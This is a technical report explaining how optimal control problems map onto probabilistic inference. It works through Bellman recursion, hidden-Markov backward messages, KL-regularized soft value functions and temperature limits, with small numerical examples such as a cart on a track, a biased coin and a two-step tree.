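# Optimal control as probabilistic inference: from trajectory costs to trajectory distributions and soft value functions

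## Costs, policies and backward computation

Optimal control is the mathematics of choosing actions over time to minimize their total cost. The actions might be the thrust of a rocket or the order of jobs on a machine. Probabilistic inference works out how likely each possible value of an unobserved quantity is, given what has been observed. Researchers in several fields have found that a large family of control problems become inference problems when one converts costs into probabilities in the right way. Researchers in control and inference can then use each other's algorithms. Reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program improves its actions by trial and error, has borrowed heavily from both.

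### States, actions and costs

A control problem runs in steps $t = 1, 2, \dots, T$. At each step the system is in a state $s_t$, which includes everything about the present that matters for the future. The controller picks an action $a_t$ and incurs a cost $c(s_t, a_t)$, and the system moves to a new state. The dynamics $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ give the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. If one next state always has probability 1, the dynamics are deterministic. After the last action the controller incurs a terminal cost $g(s_{T+1})$ that depends on the final state. The number of steps $T$ is called the horizon, and here it is finite.

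A trajectory $\tau$ is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to end, and its cost is the sum

$$C(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t, a_t) + g(s_{T+1}).$$

Problems with no fixed end usually carry a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a cost $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, builds the discount into the dynamics. After any action, the system moves with probability $1-\gamma$ into an absorbing state, which it never leaves. If that state has no cost, a discount of 0.9 is equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that the task ends after each step. Derivations can therefore omit the discount without loss of generality.

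A plan is a list of actions fixed in advance. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or a probability for each action, in whatever state the system is in, and is usually written $\pi_t(a \mid s)$. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) argues for policies on the grounds that comparing all possible sequences of decisions soon becomes impractical (twenty steps with two actions each already allow more than a million sequences). Bellman blamed this difficulty on a demand for too much information. It is enough to know what to do in each state when it arises, without deciding today what to do at step fifteen. From a known starting point, a plan can do as well as a policy if the dynamics are deterministic, but not if they are random, as the example below shows.

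A policy and the dynamics together fix how likely each trajectory is:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = p(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The standard control problem is to find the policy with the lowest expected cost under this distribution. The controller can choose the factors $\pi_t$ but not the dynamics, and this restriction causes most of the difficulties when the dynamics are random.

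Control theorists minimise costs, while reinforcement learning researchers maximise rewards, which are costs with the opposite sign. *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* (Bertsekas, 2019) lists equivalent terms from the two fields, including the value of a state, which is minus the cost of starting from it. This report uses costs from here through the work on graphical models, then switches to rewards from soft Q-learning onward because the soft Q-learning literature uses them throughout.

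### The Bellman recursion

Bellman's method rests on his principle of optimality. Whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state it led to. In Bertsekas's example, if the fastest route from Los Angeles to Boston goes through Chicago, then its second part is also the fastest route from Chicago to Boston.

So one can start at the end. Let $J_t(s)$ be the cost-to-go, the lowest expected cost that the controller can achieve from state $s$ at step $t$ onward. After the last action only the terminal cost remains, so $J_{T+1}(s) = g(s)$. For every earlier step,

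$$J_t(s) = \min_a \Big[\, c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, J_{t+1}(s') \Big].$$

This is the Bellman recursion. The quantity in brackets is the Q-factor of a state and action, which is the cost of taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. The letter Q comes from Watkins's 1989 thesis, which introduced Q-learning. The optimal policy selects the action with the smallest Q-factor in each state at each step.

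A cart is on a track with three positions: left, middle and right. The controller has two actions remaining, and the goal is for the cart to finish on the right. In the left and middle positions, staying put costs 1 and moving one place to the right costs 2. On the right, the cart can only stay, at no cost. Finishing on the left or in the middle costs 4. The table shows the calculation, which runs backward in time from the left-hand column to the right-hand one.

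| Position | Terminal cost | Step 2: stay / move | $J_2$ | Step 1: stay / move | $J_1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 4 | 1+4 = 5 / 2+4 = 6 | 5 | 1+5 = 6 / 2+2 = 4 | 4 |
| Middle | 4 | 1+4 = 5 / 2+0 = 2 | 2 | 1+2 = 3 / 2+0 = 2 | 2 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From the left position, the best plan is to move twice, at a total cost of 4. The best action there depends on how many steps remain. With two steps to go, the cart should move, but with one, it can't reach the target and moving only wastes effort.

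Suppose that a move fails one time in four and leaves the cart where it was. In the middle at step 2, moving costs $2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 4 = 3$ on average, still better than staying. On the left at step 1, moving costs $2 + \tfrac34 \cdot 3 + \tfrac14 \cdot 5 = 5.5$ on average, against 6 for staying. The best fixed plan from the left is still to move twice, but its expected cost is 5.75. The policy's expected cost is 0.25 lower because, in the one case in four where the first move fails, it stays put, which costs 1 less than the plan's second move, and that move can no longer help.

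In an example this small, one could list every plan. The recursion becomes worthwhile as the horizon grows, because its work increases in proportion to the number of steps, while the number of plans multiplies at every step. Bertsekas works through a slightly larger example, scheduling four operations on a machine with setup costs between them. He first solves the schedules with two operations left, then those with three, then the whole problem, reusing the numbers from each stage in the next.

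### Entropy, KL divergence and temperature

The Bellman recursion picks one best action in each state, unless several actions tie. In problems that connect control with inference, policies spread probability over several actions, and this spread has to be measured.

The entropy of a distribution $p$ is

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x) \log p(x),$$

with natural logarithms. A policy that moves or stays with equal probability has entropy $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, the most that two options allow. One that moves with probability 0.9 has entropy 0.325, and one that always moves has entropy 0.

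The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions. It is the expected log-ratio of their probabilities, with the expectation under the first:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The divergence of the policy that moves with probability 0.9 from the even policy is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2 \approx 0.368$. Swapping the two policies gives 0.511, so the order matters and the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if $p$ gives any probability to something that $q$ rules out. If $q$ is uniform over $n$ options, the divergence equals $\log n - H(p)$, so keeping $p$ close to uniform is equivalent to keeping its entropy high.

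Temperature sets the exchange rate between divergence and cost. Suppose that a controller wants a low expected cost but also wants to stay near some reference policy, and so minimises

$$\text{expected cost} + \lambda \times \text{KL divergence from the reference}.$$

The positive number $\lambda$ is the temperature. In the cart example with reliable moves, when the cart is in the middle with one step to go, moving leads to a total cost of 2 and staying to a total cost of 5. With the even policy as the reference and $\lambda = 1$, always moving scores $2 + 0.693 = 2.693$, while moving with probability 0.9 scores $2.3 + 0.368 = 2.668$. Lower scores are better, so the policy that sometimes makes the worse move is preferred. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the scores are 2.069 and 2.337, and always moving is clearly better, though the exact optimum still leaves a tiny probability of staying. As $\lambda$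 shrinks toward zero, the problem approaches the ordinary control problem; as $\lambda$ grows, the optimal policy approaches the reference. Levine writes no temperature and scales the rewards instead, which is equivalent because only the ratio of reward to temperature matters.

### Messages in a hidden Markov model

A Markov chain is a sequence of random states in which each depends only on the one before. In a hidden Markov model, we can't see the states, only an observation that each state produces at random. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain the model with a puzzle by Jason Eisner. A climatologist in 2799 has no weather records for Baltimore in the summer of 2020, but has Eisner's diary, which records how many ice creams Eisner ate each day. The climatologist must use the diary to work out which days were hot.

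In their version, the first day is hot with probability 0.8. Each later day is hot with probability 0.6 if the previous day was hot and 0.5 if it was cold. Eisner eats one, two or three ice creams with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 on a hot day, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on a cold day. Suppose the diary shows three, one and three ice creams on successive days.

The backward message $\beta_t(i)$ is the probability of all the observations after day $t$, given that day $t$ was in state $i$. After the last day there is nothing left to explain, so the message there is 1. Earlier messages follow from later ones:

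$$\beta_t(i) = \sum_j p(j \mid i)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid j)\; \beta_{t+1}(j),$$

where $o_{t+1}$ is the next day's observation. For a hot second day this gives $0.6 \cdot 0.4 + 0.4 \cdot 0.1 = 0.28$, and for a cold one 0.25. One more step back gives 0.0836 for a hot first day and 0.0905 for a cold one. Weighting these by how well each kind of first day explains its own three ice creams gives the probability of the whole diary, about 0.0286.

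With the messages in hand, conditioning on the diary is a matter of multiplication and division. The first day was hot with probability 0.94. The transitions change too:

$$p(j \mid i, \text{later observations}) = \frac{p(j \mid i)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid j)\; \beta_{t+1}(j)}{\beta_t(i)}.$$

Without the diary, a hot first day is followed by a hot second day with probability 0.6. Conditioning on the diary lowers this to 0.40, because a single ice cream suggests a cold day. The conditioned sequence is still a Markov chain, but its transition probabilities shift toward states from which the rest of the evidence is likely.

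### Minima and sums

Both recursions start at the end of a chain and compute a number for each state that summarizes the rest of the future. Neither has to list every sequence. Jurafsky and Martin point out that $N$ hidden states over $T$ steps allow $N^T$ sequences, while a recursion over the chain needs work of order $N^2 T$. The saving is possible in both cases because a cost common to several continuations can move outside a minimum, since $\min(a+b,\, a+c) = a + \min(b,c)$, just as a common factor can move outside a sum.

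The two recursions use different operations. Bellman's recursion adds costs along the chain and takes a minimum over actions, averaging over next states when the dynamics are random, while the message recursion multiplies probabilities along the chain and sums over states. The Viterbi algorithm finds the single most probable hidden sequence by taking a maximum where the message recursion takes a sum. In the ice-cream puzzle, that sequence is hot, cold, hot, with a joint probability of 0.0128. Replacing every probability by its negative logarithm turns products into sums and the maximum into a minimum, so the Viterbi algorithm becomes a Bellman recursion for a deterministic problem. Variants of the algorithm appeared in several fields, as later happened with control as inference. Jurafsky and Martin list seven such publications between 1967 and 1974, in information theory, speech processing,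 molecular biology and computer science.

The most probable sequence carries only 45 percent of the diary's total probability, but taking the maximum discards the other seven sequences, which share the rest. Taking the minimum over costs also discards the alternatives, even those whose costs are close to the minimum.

### What the subject claims

The central claim is that the sum also has a meaning in control. If each trajectory's probability is proportional to its probability under some reference behaviour times the exponential of its negative cost, then a backward pass over sums yields the policy that best matches the resulting distribution. Written in terms of costs, that pass is a Bellman recursion with a smooth minimum over actions instead of a hard minimum.

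Levine states the equivalence as exact probabilistic inference when the dynamics are deterministic, and as variational inference, which searches for the closest distribution within a restricted family, when they are random. The restriction is needed because conditioning changes every transition probability in a chain, as it did with the weather, but a controller cannot change the probability that its cart's wheels will slip. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024, last revised December 2025) also treats the deterministic and random cases separately.

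Levine does not claim that the connection is new, and lists earlier versions under names including maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, KL-divergence control and Kalman duality, an old correspondence between controlling a system and estimating its state. The derivations differ, but Levine considers the underlying framework and objective the same. This objective penalizes departures from the reference as well as cost, so it agrees with the objective that Bellman's recursion solves only in the limit of zero temperature.

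## From a trajectory cost to a distribution, and the recursion that solves it

Suppose the dynamics are deterministic, and write $f(s,a)$ for the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$. A trajectory from a known starting state is then a sequence of actions. Its probability is the product of the probabilities the policy gives to those actions.

### The target distribution

The construction starts from a reference policy $\pi_0(a \mid s)$, which describes how the system would behave if nobody cared about cost. It may be uniform over the available actions, or it may be an existing controller. It gives every trajectory a reference probability $p_0(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)$. The target distribution reweights these probabilities by cost:

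$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{p_0(\tau)\, e^{-C(\tau)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_\tau p_0(\tau)\, e^{-C(\tau)/\lambda}.$$

If two trajectories have the same reference probability and their costs differ by $\lambda$, the lower-cost one is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. A difference of $3\lambda$ makes it about 20 times as likely. The temperature therefore has the units of cost, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes in its derivation for robot control. The book also uses the terms from physics, calling $p^*$ a Gibbs density, $Z$ the partition function and $-\lambda \log Z$ the free energy.

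Shi (2026), in *Control-Gibbs Distribution*, objects that derivations based on matching a target, or on an invented "optimality" variable, don't justify choosing this distribution over others that favour low costs. Shi instead treats the distribution as a modelling choice, with sampling from $p^*$ as the probabilistic counterpart of minimising $C$. But $p^*$ also solves a problem that can be stated without exponentials.

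### What the target distribution minimises

The problem is the one from the cart example: minimise expected cost plus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the reference. Let $q$ be any distribution over trajectories that gives no probability to trajectories the reference rules out. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[C] + \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_0) = -\lambda \log Z + \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p^*).$$

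The proof takes three lines. Taking logarithms in the definition of $p^*$ and solving for the cost gives

$$C(\tau) = \lambda \log \frac{p_0(\tau)}{p^*(\tau)} - \lambda \log Z.$$

We average both sides under $q$ and add $\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_0) = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_q[\log (q/p_0)]$ to each. The two logarithms on the right combine, $p_0$ cancels, and the right side becomes $\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_q[\log (q/p^*)] - \lambda \log Z$, as required.

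Only the last term of the identity depends on $q$, and a KL divergence is never negative. (Since $\log x \le x - 1$, the average of $\log(p^*/q)$ under $q$ is at most $\sum_\tau (p^*(\tau) - q(\tau)) \le 0$, and it is zero only if the distributions are equal.) So $p^*$ is the unique minimiser, the minimum is $-\lambda \log Z$, and any other $q$ exceeds it by $\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p^*)$.

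The argument needs no calculus. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result and several related ones from one algebraic identity and the fact that KL divergence is non-negative. Dymetman also notes that the result is called the Gibbs variational principle in probability, the variational free energy principle in physics, and the evidence lower bound in machine learning. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states the identity for rewards and uses it to train language models.

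The exact size of the shortfall matters when a controller cannot produce $p^*$, because its best choice is then the achievable distribution with the smallest KL divergence to $p^*$.

The principle of maximum entropy gives a second justification. Suppose the reference is uniform over trajectories and the expected cost is fixed at a value between the lowest cost and the reference average. The highest-entropy distribution with that expected cost has the form of $p^*$, and the chosen value determines the temperature. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues start from this principle in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Shi points out that if the expected cost were the same for every starting state, the temperature would generally differ between states, so a constant temperature is a simplification.

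### One coin toss

The smallest example comes from Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*. A coin costs 1 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The reference is a fair coin, the temperature is 1, and the controller may bias the coin as it likes. Then

$$Z = \tfrac12 e^{-1} + \tfrac12 = 0.684, \qquad p^*(\text{heads}) = \frac{0.184}{0.684} = 0.27.$$

The expected cost of this coin is 0.269 and its KL divergence from the fair coin is 0.111, for a total score of $0.380 = -\log 0.684$. A fair coin has no divergence but a higher expected cost, so it scores 0.5. A coin that always lands tails has zero expected cost but a divergence of $\log 2$, so it scores 0.693. Reducing the probability of heads from 0.269 to zero adds more divergence than it removes in expected cost. The always-tails score exceeds the minimum by 0.313, which is that coin's KL divergence from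 the optimal coin, as the identity requires.

### Working backward

For trajectories longer than a few steps, $Z$ has too many terms to add up one by one. But the exponential of a sum of costs is a product of one factor per step, so we can compute $Z$ recursively backward in time, like the message recursion in a hidden Markov model.

Define the backward message $z_t(s)$ as the expected value of $e^{-\text{future cost}/\lambda}$ when the system is in state $s$ at step $t$ and follows the reference policy from there. Todorov calls it the desirability of the state, because it is large where future costs are small. After the last action, $z_{T+1}(s) = e^{-g(s)/\lambda}$, and before that

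$$z_t(s) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{-c(s,a)/\lambda}\, z_{t+1}(f(s,a)).$$

At the starting state, $z_1(s_1) = Z$. This equation is linear in $z$, a property that Todorov exploits in a broader class of problems.

The messages also give the policy. To find the probability of an action under $p^*$, given the state so far, add up the weights of all continuations that begin with that action and divide by the weights of all continuations:

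$$\pi^*_t(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{-c(s,a)/\lambda}\, z_{t+1}(f(s,a))}{z_t(s)}.$$

Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory gives exactly $p^*(\tau)$. Each $z$ in a numerator cancels with the $z$ in the next denominator, which leaves the first denominator, $Z$, and the terminal factor. A controller that draws its actions one at a time from $\pi^*$ therefore produces the same distribution over trajectories as one that draws a whole plan from $p^*$ at the start.

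Taking logarithms puts the recursion in the language of costs. Let $V_t(s) = -\lambda \log z_t(s)$ be the soft value function, and let the soft Q-function be the cost of an action plus the soft value of the state it leads to:

$$Q_t(s,a) = c(s,a) + V_{t+1}(f(s,a)),$$

$$V_t(s) = -\lambda \log \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{-Q_t(s,a)/\lambda},$$

$$\pi^*_t(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{-(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s))/\lambda}.$$

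The first line is the ordinary Bellman equation for deterministic dynamics. The second replaces the minimum over actions with a soft minimum, to which every action contributes but low-cost actions contribute most. The third makes an action more likely than it is under the reference if its soft Q-value is below the soft value of the state, and less likely if it is above.

The variational identity also holds within each state, with actions in the role of trajectories and $Q$ in the role of cost. It follows that

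$$V_t(s) = \min_\pi \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q_t(s,a)] + \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid s)) \Big\}.$$

So $V$ is the cost-to-go for the penalised problem, including both future costs and the penalty for future departures from the reference. The divergence of a whole trajectory distribution is the sum of the expected divergences at each step.

Shi derives the same recursion in a different way. Many practical controllers plan a whole sequence of actions, carry out the first, and then plan again from the state they reach. If such a controller samples its plan from $p^*$, the probability of its first action is an integral over all the later actions. Working outward from the innermost integral yields the soft value functions one step at a time.

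### A two-step tree

At the start of a two-step task, action L has cost 1 and leads to state A, and action R has cost 0 and leads to state B. State A has two actions, both with cost 0. State B also has two, with costs 1 and 4. The reference policy is uniform, the temperature is 1, and there are no terminal costs.

The backward pass begins with the two states at the second step:

$$z(A) = \tfrac12(1 + 1) = 1, \qquad z(B) = \tfrac12(e^{-1} + e^{-4}) = 0.193.$$

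One step earlier,

$$z(\text{start}) = \tfrac12 e^{-1} \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 \cdot 0.193 = 0.280,$$

and the probability of choosing L is $0.184 / 0.280 = 0.656$. There are only four trajectories, so a direct calculation can check this.

| Trajectory | Reference probability | Cost | Weight $e^{-\text{cost}}$ | Target probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L, then first move | 1/4 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.328 |
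| L, then second move | 1/4 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.328 |
| R, then cheap move | 1/4 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.328 |
| R, then costly move | 1/4 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.016 |

The two trajectories through L add up to 0.656, as before.

An ordinary controller would be indifferent at the start, since the lowest-cost route costs 1 either way. The soft controller favors L because A has more low-cost continuations. In A it can follow the reference policy and incur no cost, so $V(A) = 0$. In B it has to depart from the reference policy. It takes the lower-cost move with probability 0.953, which is a KL divergence of 0.502 from an even choice, and its occasional higher-cost moves raise the expected cost to 1.142. The sum, $V(B) = 1.645$, is well above the cost of 1 that an ordinary controller would incur from B. The soft value is lower in states from which the task can be done in several ways, an effect Todorov describes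 as a preference for error tolerance.

Using soft values makes the probabilities of successive actions multiply to the target distribution over trajectories. Weighting each first action by the average cost that the reference policy would go on to incur, which is 1 for L and 2.5 for R, would instead give L a probability of 0.818. This is wrong because it evaluates B as if the controller would keep choosing its moves at random once there. Zhang notes the same discrepancy for language models, where the probabilities from choosing each word this way generally do not multiply to the target distribution over whole responses.

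The preference for many continuations can also do harm. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which half of the first actions lead to a good state and half to a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the actions earn a reward of 1 and the rest incur a penalty of 20. In the bad state, every action incurs a penalty of 1. With a uniform reference, a temperature of 1 and no discounting (the paper's version has a slight discount), the message is $0.1e = 0.272$ for the good state and $e^{-1} = 0.368$ for the bad one. The soft-optimal policy therefore goes to the bad state 57 percent of the time, although only the good state offers a positive reward. More training would not help, because this policy is the optimum of the penalised problem. Lowering the temperature does help, and below about 0.87 the policy favours the good state.

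### The two limits of the temperature

The next table shows the tree at four temperatures.

| Temperature $\lambda$ | $V(\text{start})$ | Probability of L | Probability of the trajectory costing 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.029 | 0.667 | less than $10^{-13}$ |
| 1 | 1.271 | 0.656 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 1.670 | 0.535 | 0.198 |
| 100 | 1.742 | 0.504 | 0.244 |

At high temperatures, where the target distribution is close to the reference, $V(\text{start})$ approaches the reference policy's average cost, which is 1.75.

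At low temperatures the recursion approaches Bellman's. $Z$ is at least as large as the contribution of the lowest-cost trajectories, so $V(\text{start})$ exceeds the lowest cost by at most $\lambda \log(1/p_0(\text{lowest-cost}))$. In the tree, three of the four trajectories have the lowest cost, so the bound is $0.288\lambda$. Some writers leave the reference probabilities out of the sum, which puts their soft minimum below the true minimum. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, give the bound for two terms at temperature 1 as $\log 2$.

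As the temperature $\lambda$ goes to zero, the probability of L approaches 2/3, even though both first actions become equally good, because three trajectories share the lowest cost and two of them begin with L. At low temperature $V(B)$ is almost exactly $1 + \lambda \log 2$, since half of B's moves are low-cost, so the Q-values of R and L differ by about $\lambda \log 2$. This difference vanishes with $\lambda$, but the policy divides it by $\lambda$ before taking the exponential, so the odds of L over R stay near two to one.

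Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions. As the temperature goes to zero, the soft-optimal policy converges to the optimal policy with the smallest average divergence from the reference over the states it visits. In the tree, choosing L two thirds of the time gives a divergence of 0.288, compared with 0.347 for an even split. In one of the paper's examples, the limiting policy never takes one of two equally good actions.

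They also offer a way to get the even split. The controller computes its Q-values at one temperature and acts on them at a higher one. Both temperatures then go to zero, with the lower one shrinking faster so that its ratio to the higher one also goes to zero. In the tree, Q-values computed at temperature 0.01 differ by only 0.007. A controller that acts on them at temperature 0.1 chooses L with probability 0.517, and lowering both temperatures in this way brings the probability closer to 1/2.

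The limit recovers ordinary optimal control only if the reference assigns the best actions nonzero probability. In another example from Jhaveri and colleagues, the actions are the numbers between 0 and 1, and only 1/2 earns a reward. A uniform reference assigns that action zero probability, so the reward doesn't affect the soft value at any temperature.

Very low temperatures also cause practical problems. Todorov used the limit to compute shortest paths on a map of internet routers. He raised the step cost until the divergence hardly mattered, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature. Rounding the soft values gave the exact path lengths over a wide range of step costs, but when the step cost was too high, some messages became too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. Shi analyses a different method, which samples action sequences from $p^*$ by following the gradient of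 the cost and adding noise. Shi's guarantee requires a low temperature for the samples to be nearly optimal, but the number of iterations it requires grows exponentially as the temperature falls.

### Why an exponential

The recursion requires a weight function $w$ that decreases with cost and turns sums into products, so that the weight of a trajectory is the product of the weights of its steps. A decreasing function with $w(x+y) = w(x)\,w(y)$ for all costs must be an exponential, and the temperature is its only free parameter.

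Choosing KL divergence as the penalty also leads to an exponential optimum. Dai and Du consider a broad family of divergences, each built from a different convex function of the ratio $q/p_0$, and only KL divergence gives this form. Others give power laws, some with heavier tails and some with zero probability beyond a certain cost.

Two tosses of Todorov's coin show the problem with the other penalties. Suppose the penalty is half the average squared deviation of $q/p_0$ from 1, with the average taken under the reference. The optimal weight is then linear in the total cost. For one toss, this changes the probability of heads only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25. For two tosses, two tails have probability 0.5, each sequence with a single head has probability 0.25, and two heads have probability 0. So after a head, the second toss must come up tails, while after a tail it comes up heads with probability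 1/3. The second toss depends on the first even though neither toss affects the other's cost, and a controller would have to remember how much cost it had already accumulated. With exponential weights, the past cost contributes a common factor that cancels, so each toss comes up heads with probability 0.27 regardless of earlier tosses.

### Uniform policies and uniform counts

In the tree, every state has two actions, so a uniform policy makes all four trajectories equally likely. This is not true when states have different numbers of actions. Suppose we remove the costly move from B and set all remaining costs to zero. A uniform policy then takes the one trajectory through B half the time and each of the two through A a quarter of the time. To make all three trajectories equally likely, the controller has to choose L with probability 2/3.

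Many papers leave out the reference policy and reward entropy directly, minimising expected cost minus $\lambda$ times the entropy of the trajectory. This is equivalent to using a reference in which all trajectories are equally likely. The soft minimum becomes $-\lambda \log \sum_a e^{-Q(s,a)/\lambda}$, without the factor $\pi_0$. If every state has $n$ actions, the soft value is lower than under a uniform reference policy by $\lambda \log n$ per step, and the policy is unchanged. If the number of actions varies, the reduction is larger in states with more actions, which favours those states. Levine assumes a constant probability for every action and remarks that this loses no generality, because any other reference can be included in the reward. In terms of costs, this means adding $-\lambda \log \pi_0(a \mid s)$ to the cost of each action. For a uniform reference policy, the added cost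 is $\lambda \log n$ in a state with $n$ actions.

*Localization of maximal entropy random walk* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2008) studies the difference without costs, by comparing two random walks on a network. The ordinary walk picks uniformly among the neighbouring nodes, while the maximal entropy walk makes all paths of a given length between the same two nodes equally likely. The two are identical if every node has the same number of neighbours, as on a regular square grid. The maximal entropy walk steps from node $i$ to a neighbour $j$ with probability $\psi_j / (\kappa \psi_i)$, where $\psi$ is the leading eigenvector of the network's adjacency matrix and $\kappa$ is its eigenvalue. This is the soft policy for a very long task with no costs, with $\psi$ as the backward message.

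When Burda and colleagues removed a small random fraction of the links from a grid, the ordinary walker spent three quarters as much time at a node with a missing link as at an intact one. But the maximal entropy walker eventually spent nearly all its time in the largest roughly circular region without defects, because more paths are available there.

Counting trajectories also causes problems when only the outcome matters. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, give the example of building small molecules by adding one fragment at a time. One molecule can be assembled in two orders, and two others in only one order each. The cost depends only on the finished molecule, so both orders get the full weight $e^{-C/\lambda}$, and the first molecule turns up twice as often, relative to the others, as its cost warrants.

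## Random dynamics give two different recursions

When the dynamics are random, the reference distribution contains the transition probabilities as well as the reference policy. For a known starting state,

$$p_0(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

and the target distribution is still $p^*(\tau) = p_0(\tau)\, e^{-C(\tau)/\lambda} / Z$. The difficulty is that reweighting by cost changes the odds of the transitions too, so in general no policy can produce $p^*$. One option is to take the action probabilities from $p^*$ anyway, which is exact conditioning. The other is to find the policy that comes closest to $p^*$ while the transition probabilities stay as they are, which is the fixed-dynamics solution.

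### Exact conditioning

The backward message now averages over next states as well as actions:

$$z_t(s) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{-c(s,a)/\lambda} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, z_{t+1}(s').$$

With $V_t = -\lambda \log z_t$ as before, the soft Q-function becomes

$$Q_t(s,a) = c(s,a) - \lambda \log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-V_{t+1}(s')/\lambda}.$$

The formulas that turn $Q$ into $V$ and into a policy stay the same. Under $p^*$, however, the transitions have new probabilities:

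$$p^*(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)\, z_{t+1}(s')}{\sum_{s''} p(s'' \mid s,a)\, z_{t+1}(s'')}.$$

Conditioning on the ice-cream diary corrected the weather probabilities in the same way. But the diary was evidence about days that had already happened, while a low future cost is only a goal.

Levine points out that a single very good outcome can dominate the sum over next states, even if other outcomes are likely and terrible. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) says that exact inference assumes the next state will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) calls the problem optimistic inference and still lists it as a known challenge.

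### Freezing the transitions

To see where the optimism enters, let $q$ be a trajectory distribution with its own policy $\pi$ and its own transition probabilities $q(s' \mid s,a)$. The logarithm of its ratio to the reference has two parts:

$$\log \frac{q(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)} + \sum_t \log \frac{q(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}.$$

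The target distribution results from choosing the policy and transitions together to minimise expected cost plus $\lambda$ times the average of this whole expression. Levine interprets it as the plan of a controller that can change the dynamics but is penalised for deviating from the true ones.

Levine's remedy is to freeze the transitions by requiring $q(s' \mid s,a) = p(s' \mid s,a)$. Every term in the second sum is then $\log 1 = 0$, and the objective reduces to

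$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

This equals $-\lambda \log Z + \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi \,\|\, p^*)$ by the variational identity, so the policy that minimises it produces the achievable trajectory distribution closest to the target $p^*$ in KL divergence.

The same objective comes out of variational inference. Levine attaches an optimality variable to each step, an invented yes/no variable whose probability of "yes" is $e^{-c/\lambda}$ (this needs costs that are never negative, which one can arrange by adding a constant). With another such variable for the terminal cost, the probability under the reference that every answer is "yes" is $Z$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, so for any policy

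$$\log Z = \log \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{p_0(\tau)\, e^{-C(\tau)/\lambda}}{p_\pi(\tau)}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)} - \frac{C(\tau)}{\lambda}\right].$$

The transition probabilities cancel because they appear in both $p_0$ and $p_\pi$. The right side is the variational lower bound. Multiplying it by $-\lambda$ gives the penalised cost above, so maximising the bound minimises that cost.

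The recursion follows by working backward. Suppose $V_{t+1}$ is the lowest penalised cost from step $t+1$ on. In state $s$ at step $t$, the policy has to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big[c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s')\Big] + \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Call the quantity in brackets $Q_t(s,a)$. As in the deterministic case, the lowest achievable value $V_t(s)$ is the soft minimum of $Q_t$, and the matching soft policy attains it. The fixed-dynamics recursion is therefore

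$$Q_t(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s'),$$

with a soft minimum over actions and an ordinary average over next states. Ziebart had reached this recursion in 2010 by way of causal entropy.

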